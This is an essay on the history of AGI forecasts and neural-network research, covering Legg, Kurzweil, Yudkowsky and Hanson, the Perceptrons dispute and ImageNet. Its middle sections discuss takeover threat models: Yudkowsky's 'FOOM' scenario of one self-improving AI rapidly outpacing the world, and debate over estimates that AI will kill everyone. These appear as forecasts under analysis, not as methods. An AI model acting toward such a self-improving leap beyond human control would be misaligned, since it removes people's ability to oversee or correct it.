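The first two forecasts, much like Goertzel's, had conditions that nobody met. But in his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec wrote of human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", and he later raised his estimate of the computing power needed a hundredfold. By that later estimate, an Apollo-sized project would probably have failed. His forecast date was stable from the mid-1980s on, and the hardware arrived roughly on schedule. By 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do nearly $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations a second, although these operations are less flexible than the instructions he was counting.

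### Legg's dates and his guess about the cortex

At the end of 2009, Legg was working among neuroscientists at University College London. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his yearly review of his predictions, he wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but now added a mean of 2028 and a 90% confidence range of 2018 to 2036.

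He thought computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle. He predicted that by 2020 a supercomputer would do about $10^{18}$ calculations a second, and the fastest machine that year reached a little under half of that. He had also noticed that graphics cards sped up the training of large deep belief networks about a hundredfold. These many-layered networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006, learned to model unlabelled data one layer at a time. Three years before AlexNet, few people interested in AGI were considering both the growth of supercomputers and the use of graphics cards to train neural networks.

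That left the algorithms, for which Legg looked to the brain. He saw it as a sensible design for an AGI, with a system for learning from rewards (reinforcement learning) underneath a cortex that builds up layers of abstraction. Neuroscientists told him that they would understand the reward system within ten years. He expected little help from research on the cortex for at least five years, but he guessed that within ten years deep belief networks and several related techniques would produce models powerful enough to "fill the role of cortex within an AGI".

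Legg guessed well what kind of system would work, but not which techniques it would use. Language models learn a layered model of sequences and can generate new ones, much as he described, and GPT-2 appeared within the ten years he gave. But developers use none of the techniques he listed to build today's leading models. Reinforcement learning became important for training them, as he expected, though new discoveries about the brain contributed little to this. Legg was also unimpressed by cognitive science, which he found "almost like philosophy". In Müller and Bostrom's poll three years later, respondents chose cognitive science more often than any other approach.

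At the end of 2011 Legg kept his dates and added a nearer forecast. Within eight years he expected an "impressive proto-AGI", a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. The nearest match is probably Gato, a single network that Legg's own company, DeepMind, presented in 2022. It captioned pictures, chatted, played video games and stacked blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. The forecast was therefore only two or three years early, and it was right about learning.

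Legg's main forecast is still unresolved. In September 2026 he said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*), so by his own judgment his most likely year passed without it. He had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came, and he himself disputed Jensen Huang's announcement that it had. He still gives even odds for 2028, but only for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects a system that matches exceptional human achievements three to six years later.

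Legg's confidence deserves more scrutiny than his central date. Carl Shulman, a reader of the 2009 post, objected that others with similar knowledge disagreed, so Legg needed a good explanation for being 90% sure of an 18-year window. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed the relevant fields mostly agreed with him, but admitted that they were probably a biased sample. He also doesn't seem to have settled on one distribution. At the end of 2011 he described a log-normal curve with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, which implies a 90% chance of AGI by about 2036. Around the same time, he gave 2050 as his 90% date in Alexander Kruel's interview series.

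Legg's later accounts of his reasoning are tidier than the 2009 post. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He reasoned that as computing power and data grew exponentially, algorithms that could use more of both would become more valuable, so people would look for such algorithms and find them. He expected that in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This explains what happened well, but the 2009 post has no argument about the quantity of data, and in *DeepMind* (2022), a company podcast, Legg remembered having "always" put the even odds at around 2030. He may well have believed all of it in 2001, but the written forecasts are better evidence than his recollections.

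### Kurzweil and Schmidhuber

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 in his books of 1999 and 2005, and he still defends that forecast in *The Singularity is Nearer*. If AGI arrives within a few years of 2029, his prediction will be one of the best long-range forecasts in the field's history.

Kurzweil expected human-level AI to come from copying the brain. In *'Human' machines* (1999), he told The Christian Science Monitor that by 2029 people would be able to scan someone's brain and re-create its processes in a computer. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, summarises his 2005 argument that brain scans were improving exponentially and models of the brain would follow close behind, though language models ended up needing no such scans. He was also too optimistic about hardware. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, quotes his forecast that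 by 2019 a $4,000 computer would do 20 million billion calculations a second. The post compares this with an Apple desktop, which is a little unfair because graphics cards were faster, but even several of the best consumer cards fell short by a factor of more than a hundred at ordinary precision. His wider record is mixed. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) says an earlier review found his predictions for 2009 about half right, and calls that pretty good for a ten-year forecast.

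Schmidhuber based his long-range forecast, like his half-joking one for 2015, on a pattern in which the gaps between great events seemed to shrink. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he wondered whether this was just an effect of how people remember the past, but in *When creative machines overtake man* (2012) he still placed the point of convergence around 2040. He made a better argument about hardware, correctly predicting that cheap computing would make neural networks far more capable. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he noted that computers got about ten times faster per dollar every five years. Over 25 years that is a factor of 100,000, enough to take his LSTM networks from a billion connections to 100,000 billion, which he considered roughly the size of a human cortex. Developers have since largely replaced LSTM with the transformer, though Gwern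 thinks LSTM-like networks would probably have worked as well, at greater cost.

### Why the scaling view looked like a fringe theory

Gwern calls the strong form of this view the scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions on ever more data, and more sophisticated abilities will appear because they help with the task. For example, a network learning to predict text first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. After that, it can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt. To predict as well as a person in every case, it would have to learn most of what a person knows.

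Gwern followed AI from 2004 and was highly sceptical of this idea at first. To him it "smacked of numerology", because its supporters extrapolated computing power and assumed the algorithms would follow, when no known algorithm became generally intelligent with more power. The argument about text had a similar weakness. Perfect prediction would require understanding, but so would many other impossible feats, and AIXI was already an example of a method that was ideal in theory and useless in practice. A real network might have needed more text than exists, or stopped improving while it was still learning surface patterns.

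What eventually answered these doubts was measurement. By 2020 OpenAI's researchers had found that a language model's prediction error $L$ fell smoothly as they increased the computation $C$ used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days:

$$L \approx 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

For GPT-3, this curve gives an error of about 1.73, and a thousand times more computation would reduce it to about 1.24. Nobody had such a curve before 2012. Even in 2020, Gwern knew of no one who had predicted in numbers where GPT-3's new abilities would appear, and had expected the gains to fade before a network reached GPT-3's size. So an expert who rejected the scaling view in 2005 was rejecting a claim that had very little direct evidence.

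In 2023, during an online discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early doubts about neural networks, Gwern wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about deep learning's prospects and timing, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things, above all the value of neuroscience. Gwern rated Moravec as pretty good, but thought he had played down training and expected too much of robots. This assessment is useful but too simple. Three years earlier, Gwern had credited Schmidhuber, Moravec, Ilya Sutskever "and a few others" with the theory that made deep learning easy to predict. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio also backed the right method for decades. Legg is the sole exception only if being right required publishing a predicted date as well as backing the right method, and few of the people building neural networks published a date.

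### Luck or skill?

Suppose 40 people each choose at random among eight approaches to AGI. On average five of them choose the right one, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{40} \approx 0.995.$$

If 40 people each pick one of eight approaches and one of five decades at random, we should expect one of them to get both right. Years later, that person's forecast would look much like Legg's. Many more than 40 people published opinions about AGI before 2012, so one good forecast is not evidence of skill.

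Finding out that a particular person was right does tell us something, though less than it seems to. Say that one forecaster in ten is skilled, that skilled forecasters choose the right approach half the time, and that the rest choose at random. A correct choice then raises the probability that its author is skilled from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.125} \approx 31\%.$$

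If skilled forecasters also get the decade right half the time, and others one time in five, the chance that a forecaster who got both right is skilled rises to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but it is typical that a single success, even an impressive one, could well be luck.

The four forecasters also don't count as four separate successes, because they largely made the same prediction about computing power. Legg took his view from Kurzweil's book, and Schmidhuber cited both Moravec and Kurzweil.

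The case that they were skilled rather than lucky rests on their shared argument, which they stated years before the result and which included claims people could check along the way. Moravec said that AI had stalled because its programs had been stuck with the same computing power, and that progress would resume as ordinary researchers got more of it. That fairly describes how AlexNet came about, and someone guessing at random would have had no reason to get the mechanism right.

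But confidence in hardware wasn't enough. De Garis and Markram also expected growing computing power to give them artificial brains, and both failed. Kurzweil's method, which relied on brain scans, was closer to Markram's than to that of today's developers. Legg had an advantage over all three because he expected machines to learn what the cortex does before anyone understood how the cortex does it. Trends in computer prices can't explain that judgment, which is the best evidence of research taste in any of these forecasts.

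Some of these people also acted on their beliefs, which shows at least that they were sincere. Legg argued in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* for backing several AGI teams and dropping those that stalled. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, when he says other researchers would roll their eyes at the mention of AGI. Sutskever helped build AlexNet and then co-founded OpenAI. He later said that the ideas had all been there, but that the field had lacked data, computing power and the "conviction" that combining them would work.

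Gwern thinks the difference in conviction decided which company built GPT-3. By this account, DeepMind believed in a weaker form of scaling, in which researchers would still have to find the right algorithm for each part of the brain's work and would use large computers to help them search. Legg had written almost exactly that in 2009. OpenAI had less money but was more willing to bet it on making a simple network bigger. Legg had published the better forecast, but DeepMind followed the part that turned out to be wrong.

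## How Yudkowsky and Hanson judged neural networks, and the dispute over their record

Eliezer Yudkowsky left thousands of pages of writing, beginning with mailing-list messages from his teens, while most people who made forecasts about AGI before 2012 left only a few dated statements. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which set out to build AGI and later turned to making it safe. By 2022 he was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Other researchers have gone through his early work to decide how far to trust him, and they disagree about what they found.

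### A plan to build AGI by about 2010

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a "seed AI", a program that improves itself, to surpass human intelligence. By 2001 he had a plan for building one and expected success "probably around 2008 or 2010". In those two years he had founded an institute to do the work, and his forecast had moved about ten years closer. He gave a range of 2005 to 2020 and called the date only a guess, but 2020 passed without such a system. Each forecast appears in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, or in the discussion below it.

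Yudkowsky (2002) set out the theory behind the plan in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which later appeared in Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book. He described intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another like the organs of a body, which dies without a heart. The mind he proposed had five levels: computer code, senses, concepts drawn from the senses, thoughts that combine concepts, and deliberation, which strings thoughts together to solve a problem. To decide whether a sofa will fit through a door, such a mind would combine its concepts of the two into a mental picture, then picture the sofa at one angle after another.

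He used evolution to argue that designers should be reluctant to leave parts out. Suppose an eye needs five genes, for the retina, the lens and so on, and each occurs independently in 20% of a population. The chance that an individual has all five is

$$0.2^5 = \frac{1}{3125}.$$

A gene for one part of a complex organ is of little use until the genes for its other parts are common, so complex organs end up nearly the same in every member of a species. On this view, the human mind contains much shared machinery, and any of it may matter. Yudkowsky accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence, and blamed it for the field's past failures.

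Yudkowsky listed neural networks among the standard tools that could not replace a complete system. But he allowed that, with enough computing power, people could train them on any problem where small improvements lead toward a solution. If he had taken that condition seriously, he might have asked how many problems would qualify once computers were a million times faster. He instead concluded that "genericity is not the same as generality".

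In 2002, Yudkowsky's views were close to those of the integrative researchers, and like them he underestimated how much structure training could supply. But he gave up his theory sooner than most of them did, writing on his website before the book came out that he no longer considered it useful for building an AI from scratch. In 2005, however, he was still looking for a very small, brilliant team to work from a deeper successor theory. No well-known AI system uses either theory.

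### What he wrote about neural networks in 2008

Yudkowsky had been arguing about neural networks since his teens. In September 1998 Emmanuel Charpentier, a member of the same mailing list, wrote that existing networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that it was easy to foresee memory, analogy and imagination emerging from later ones. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* by describing the two camps. Charpentier's guess has held up well, although he gave little reason for it beyond the success of simple networks and the example of the brain.

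Ten years later Yudkowsky rejected the choice between the camps. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a blog post of 17 November 2008, he complained that strangers always asked him whether he built neural networks or expert systems. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, summarises the post as arguing that these are just two of many possible designs. Yudkowsky thought old-fashioned symbolic programs would not become generally intelligent even on a computer the size of the moon. He added that neural networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, but said this alone supported no conclusion.

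The post also clearly explains back-propagation, which he called "ridiculously simple". By his count, researchers took seventeen years to get from the first trainable networks to this method. He inferred that a theory of safe AI might also take decades, and that people should therefore start on one before AGI was close. He admired a robot that learned to run in about a minute, using some twenty artificial neurons. Each neuron had its own equation, and the builders knew how the whole network worked.

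In *Failure By Affective Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky observed that promoters of new AI methods described the old ones as centralised, rigid and logical, and their own as distributed, flexible and creative. He argued that people liked the second set of words and so came to expect general intelligence from a method without being able to explain how it would produce any. He warned, "If you are hoping that your AI design will work, it will fail."

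That rule amounts to a prediction, and the prediction has held up poorly. The people who built AlexNet and GPT-3 had good reasons for hope, but they could not have explained in advance which abilities would appear or how. Inventors have often succeeded with even less understanding. The Montgolfier brothers, for example, flew their balloon while believing that smoke lifted it. Yudkowsky wanted an even stricter standard for safety, under which a builder should feel forced to believe that the system will be friendly. The success of deep learning doesn't refute that standard, because trial and error works much less well when a single error could leave no chance to try again.

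### Did he doubt that networks would work, or that they would be safe?

Critics read these posts as a failed prediction. In a comment under the November post, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "no fan of neurons". Elsewhere he mocked people who had been calling neural networks a revolutionary new idea for three decades. His rule about hope also counts against the networks of 2008, because their supporters had little besides hope to go on.

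Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was only attacking bad arguments. He denied that resembling a brain makes a program intelligent, but a person can reject that argument for neural networks and still accept its conclusion. In a 2008 book chapter on global risks, he wrote that neural networks had grown more powerful over decades but that users had no idea how they reached their decisions. His nightmare was a stock of mature, powerful methods that could produce AI but not safe AI. Gwern, who has followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, remembers him consistently saying that such methods would be extremely dangerous when they worked.

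In 2023, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more transformer layers to lead all the way to AGI, and that GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes. These remarks show that he doubted what networks could do as well as whether they would be safe, and that his doubts lasted well beyond AlexNet. They don't prove what he meant in 2008, since the transformer didn't exist then.

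Some defenders go further and suggest that Yudkowsky privately expected neural networks to succeed but kept quiet to avoid speeding up dangerous research. He could have recorded that prediction without disclosing it by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a text, and later revealing the text to show that it existed at the time. Nobody has pointed to such a hash. Someone trying to keep attention away from neural networks would also have had little reason to keep writing about them.

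The texts best fit the reading that Yudkowsky thought neural networks could in principle lead to AGI, did not expect them to do so soon, and would have been sorry if they did. That is not a false prediction, but it is still evidence about his research taste. A student who took his advice in 2009 would have studied probability theory, looked for a design that people could understand from first principles, and avoided the method that was about to succeed. But the student would have been well prepared to find that developers still can't fully explain why today's networks do what they do.

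### Insight against content: the debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson covered much more than neural networks. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The collected exchange, published in 2013, runs to more than 700 pages.

Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM" at some point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post that scores the debate, quotes him defining this as one system improving within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else and could quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. He imagined a small team in a basement combining published science with a few deep insights of its own, until its program was smart enough to rewrite itself. Hanson thought intelligence depended mostly on a large stock of useful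 content, much as he had told Moravec in 1998. He did not expect any one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world, because content takes many people a long time to build and spreads between groups.

Garfinkel lists the main reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting so much from so little:

- A person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated beside a computer operating system.
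- Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, whose brains have mostly the same architecture.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

These are reasonable arguments that the program for a mind could be short, and the code that defines and trains a language model is short. They are much weaker arguments that such a program could run with little computing power. Garfinkel points out that a human-level system might need fewer than ten million lines of code and still be impossible until enough computing power is available. Natural selection is especially weak evidence for low computing needs, because it took billions of years and an immense number of organisms. And a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so that comparison supports scaling about as well as it supports a key insight.

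| Claim | Who made it | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small team with little computing power will get to AGI | Yudkowsky | Wrong so far: large companies with huge data centres lead |
| One general design will beat a collection of special ones | Yudkowsky | Right: one kind of network handles language, code and images |
| Content and computing power matter more than insight | Hanson | Mostly right |
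| Cyc is a promising way to gather content | Hanson | Wrong |
| A mind will need many different modules | Hanson | Mostly wrong |
| No project will get far ahead of the rest | Hanson | Right so far |
| Going from roughly human to far superhuman ability will take decades | Hanson | Unresolved, but looks too slow |
| One AI will leap ahead within weeks or hours | Yudkowsky | Has not happened, but he set no deadline |

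*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson a slight edge overall, though one reader objected that it credits him with predictions he would not have agreed with. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano also thinks progress has been closer to Hanson's picture in being gradual and widespread, but that Hanson's predicted dates looked bad. Gwern is amazed that anyone could think deep learning vindicated Hanson. Gwern argues that a few dozen lines of code can describe the design of a modern network, and that this one design has taken over entire fields where experts used to build a separate model for each problem. Yudkowsky believes he came out ahead.

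They disagree partly because deep learning fits part of each man's view. It uses a short, general program, as Yudkowsky expected, but that program needs an enormous amount of content and computation, as Hanson expected. Neither man proposed that a neural network could get the content on its own by learning to predict text. Hanson looked to Cyc's hand-entered facts and to whole brain emulation, while Yudkowsky looked for a theory. Hanson's general view was the better guide to how much money and hardware AI would need, but an investor who followed his specific suggestions would have missed deep learning too.

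It is still unclear whether AI will improve in a sudden leap. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so in a loose sense AI has begun to improve itself. So far the gains have come over months, and several companies have made them at about the same time. Gwern suggested in 2022 that rivals catch up quickly because the methods are so simple that a short description conveys most of the idea. If so, Yudkowsky was right to believe in simple designs, but their simplicity undermines his expectation that one team would pull far ahead.

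### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay proposing that humanity aim to "die with dignity", since it would probably not survive AI. Garfinkel responded that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He offered six examples from Yudkowsky's record. The two he considered fairly clear-cut were Yudkowsky's plan to build AGI by about 2010 and his forecast in the late 1990s that molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010 and by default lead to human extinction.

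The remaining examples include the FOOM debate and two arguments about AI risk that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky treated as stronger than they were. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly drawn lessons from this mixed record. He called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would surely look better. A list chosen for its failures can't be used to calculate a success rate, but it can show that someone repeated a kind of mistake. In both clear cases, Yudkowsky wrongly expected a world-changing technology within about a decade.

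Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky had made these forecasts when he was between about 17 and 21 and had since disowned his writing from that period. Habryka compared the critique to digging up someone's old school essays. Garfinkel answered that few young people found an organisation and spend years working on the ideas in a school essay, and that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one about AI. Garfinkel had a point, but so did Habryka when he objected to Garfinkel's later remark that Yudkowsky had been overconfident "at each stage" of his career, since both clear cases come from the beginning of it. The 2008 posts and the debate with Hanson are better evidence about Yudkowsky's adult judgment, because he was 29 by then.

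One commenter wondered whether anyone could fairly count a failed forecast of extinction, since if it had come true nobody would be around to give the forecaster credit. Another replied with a story. Your friend is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If ten minutes pass quietly, the probability that he is right falls to

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5^{10}}{0.99 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.01} \approx 9\%.$$

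The first commenter conceded the point. Survival does count as evidence against a forecast of doom, provided that the forecast had a date.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the method itself was unfair to people who publish. He argued that other thinkers escape such criticism mostly because they made no big claims, and he called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. His argument is a good reason to compare Yudkowsky's claims with what others were saying about the same questions at the time. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of 2020 was too early, but as another commenter noted, almost everyone else then would have put the chance of AGI in the 2020s close to zero.

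Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, though not nearly to 50%. The person's early warning may have been valuable even though their estimate may have been far too high.

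Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute and defended him on most points, conceded the main criticism of Yudkowsky's judgment about neural networks. He agreed that Yudkowsky loses credit for not predicting the enormous success of deep learning, compared with Shane Legg and with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In Bensinger's view, Yudkowsky had put too high a probability on finding a clean, understandable route to AGI and too low a probability on a messy one that relied on brute force. Bensinger still thought Hanson's predictions had been worse.

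Ngo and another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, went on to argue about how much Yudkowsky's overconfidence matters in practice. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims his research depends on, and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo would halve the 90% to correct for overconfidence and then give the result 30% of the weight:

$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.10 \approx 0.21.$$

This roughly doubles the estimated value of the research, which Ngo considered small compared with the other uncertainties in funding it. Shah replied that people also have to choose between causes. Preventing a pandemic from wiping out humanity only helps in the long run if AI does not do so first. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone should value that work 5,000 times as highly as someone who puts the chance at 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's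 real estimate was nearer 95%. At 95%, the ratio would still be ten to one, enough to change how a funder divides its money.

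## What conferences and funders backed before neural networks succeeded

Yudkowsky and Hanson could only argue about which research would work, but conference reviewers and funding agencies also helped decide which research was done. Most of these reviewers and agencies turned away from neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and again around 2000.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt showed the press a simulated perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded the work. The perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view in 97 out of 100 trials. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that this perceptron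 could not have told a square from a triangle of about the same size, because it judged similarity by how much two images overlapped.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about four years working out the mathematics of perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, and published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The network they studied has a layer of fixed detectors, each of which receives input from part of a picture. Training changes only the weights that an output unit applies to the detectors' signals. The output unit multiplies each signal by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

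One of their proofs concerns whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. It uses figures made of three long parallel lines, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go the same way, one of the outer lines is left unattached, so the figure is connected only when one stroke goes up and the other goes down.

Now suppose that no detector can see both ends. Let $L$ be the total from detectors at the left end, $R$ the total from those at the right, and $M$ the rest, with the threshold at zero. To get the first three cases right, the network needs

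$$L_{\text{up}}+M+R_{\text{up}}\le 0,\qquad L_{\text{down}}+M+R_{\text{up}}>0,\qquad L_{\text{up}}+M+R_{\text{down}}>0.$$

Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives $L_{\text{down}}+M+R_{\text{down}}>0$, so the network must wrongly classify the fourth figure as connected, however it is trained. Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points in a picture is odd only if at least one detector receives input from the whole picture.

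David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't do these things at a glance either, such as seeing whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. He argued more convincingly that researchers had meant the single-layer network only as a first step. An extra layer between the detectors and the output solves the problem, because a unit in that layer can respond to "both strokes down" and correct the total. Rosenblatt and others knew this before the book came out, but they had no good way to train the extra layer.

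Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for deeper networks, rather than a proof, and called testing that judgement an important research problem. It became clear that they were wrong when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation in 1986.

### Did the book end the funding?

Minsky at one time thought that *Perceptrons*, his book with Papert, had ended research on perceptrons. He told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on them, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988, with neural networks back in fashion, Papert was making fun of this history in *One AI or Many?*, which retells it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences and includes him as a character. Papert complained that AI researchers had taken the book as proof that all neural networks were bad, although more than half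 of it was about things perceptrons could do.

Neural network research was losing people and money before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, which makes it hard to blame the book alone for the decline. By then, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money for its network, Minos, in 1966 and switched to symbolic robotics. Marvin Denicoff, who handled grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book appeared. Denicoff's office typically had $40,000 or $50,000 to give. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Congress then required military research money to go to projects with direct military relevance, and Rosenblatt's remaining grants dwindled. He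 died in a boating accident in 1971.

Results were also poor. Minos had 6,600 adjustable weights. In one test, its builders trained it on 75 pictures of map symbols. It was still making about five mistakes per pass on those same pictures after 75 passes, when the slide projector broke.

Olazaran argues that the evidence never forced anyone to give up on neural networks as a whole. He thinks people read *Perceptrons* as if it did because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own laboratories, computers and patrons, and its researchers benefited from having no credible rival. He seems right about multilayer networks, since the book offered an intuitive judgement about them rather than a proof. But he goes too far in arguing that technical superiority can never settle a scientific controversy. His own interviews and records show that researchers left partly because their machines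 worked badly and they couldn't train a second layer.

The book probably finished off a field that was already in trouble, but AI as a whole was not collapsing. According to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, membership of the main American interest group for AI almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, from 1,241 to 3,500. The same article reports that ARPA's spending on AI in the 1960s was said to exceed everyone else's combined. MIT and Stanford got most of the money without having to compete formally for it. When one agency provides that much of the funding, its opinion of a method matters far more than anyone else's.

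It is hard to know whether more money would have helped. In a discussion of Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy*, one commenter noted that several of the best-known networks of the 1990s had only around 20,000 connections. TD-Gammon, which learned to play backgammon, took about $2\times10^{13}$ arithmetic operations to train. The fastest computer of 1970, which cost millions of dollars, did roughly ten million operations a second and would have needed about 23 days. The commenter thought $10,000 worth of 1970 hardware could have done it in a day, but this assumes far too low a price for computing. A very determined sponsor could have funded the training, but only if somebody had known which training method to run.

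### Clean theory and rejected papers

Back-propagation made neural networks popular again for about a decade. Yann LeCun's networks at Bell Labs learned to read handwritten digits and at one point read more than a tenth of the cheques deposited in the United States. The networks failed on larger and more varied pictures, and by the 2000s many researchers had moved to support vector machines.

A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Unlike neural networks, support vector machines could be trained without getting stuck on a solution worse than the best one, and theorems limited how much worse they were likely to do on new examples than on the examples they were trained on.

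In computer vision, experts also designed most of the system by hand. LeCun (2013) described the usual system from 2006 to 2012. A fixed program measured features such as the directions of edges in each patch of an image, a second stage grouped these measurements without labels, and only the last stage, often a support vector machine, learned from labelled examples.

Papers on neural networks became hard to publish. In 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. In his 2019 Turing Award lecture, Hinton recalled that NIPS had rejected a deep learning paper from his group in 2007 because it had already accepted one on the subject. He also said that a reviewer had told Yoshua Bengio in 2009 that papers about neural networks had no place at the International Conference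 on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2012 LeCun angrily withdrew a paper from the main computer vision conference after bad reviews. The system it described beat the published results on three standard data sets, and LeCun was amazed that reviewers considered it a weakness that the system learned all its features. ICML accepted the paper the same year.

These rejection stories come from researchers whose approach later succeeded, and nearly every researcher has a few because such conferences reject most submissions. The reasons given are more informative than the rejections themselves, since neither "We already have one of those" nor "it learns everything" is a claim that the results were wrong. Conferences also never entirely excluded neural networks. More than a year before the ImageNet result, the blog post *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011) reported four separate neural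 network sessions at that year's conference and suggested that the "once disreputable" name might be making a comeback.

### The groups that kept going

*Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes neural networks as reviving largely outside the leading AI departments, in Hinton's group in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, LeCun's in New York and Schmidhuber's in Lugano. Hinton had moved from the United States to Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on Reagan's missile defence programme.

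The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had helped bring Hinton to Toronto, agreed in 2004 to fund a programme on neural computation and perception under his leadership. Bengio and LeCun joined. The funding was modest compared with American defence research, but it let people who were isolated in their own departments meet regularly and work on the same problems. It did not cover everything they needed. In 2009, Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's graphics cards, then wrote to the company to ask for a free one, which it refused to give him.

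By then neural networks were working in speech recognition. In the summer of 2009, Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft and matched a speech recogniser that the company had been developing for more than ten years.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li set out at Princeton in 2007 to collect pictures of nearly everything people have a noun for. The project had nothing to do with neural networks at first. As a student she had built Caltech 101, a set of about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, and had seen that vision programs did better when they trained on more varied data. A few months into the new project, a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." He advised her to grow with her field rather than leap so far ahead of it.

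According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Amazon's new marketplace for small online jobs cut that to two years, and ImageNet ended up with 14 million images in almost 22,000 categories. The main computer vision conference accepted the ImageNet paper in 2009, but only as a poster. Li then started a yearly contest using a thousand of the categories.

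Support vector machines won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011. The second winner was barely better than the first, and fewer teams entered in 2011. The results seemed to support the mentor who had doubted Fei-Fei Li's project, and Li began to wonder if her bet on it had failed. Doubters had said that existing programs would not gain much from so many pictures, and they were right about the programs most people were using.

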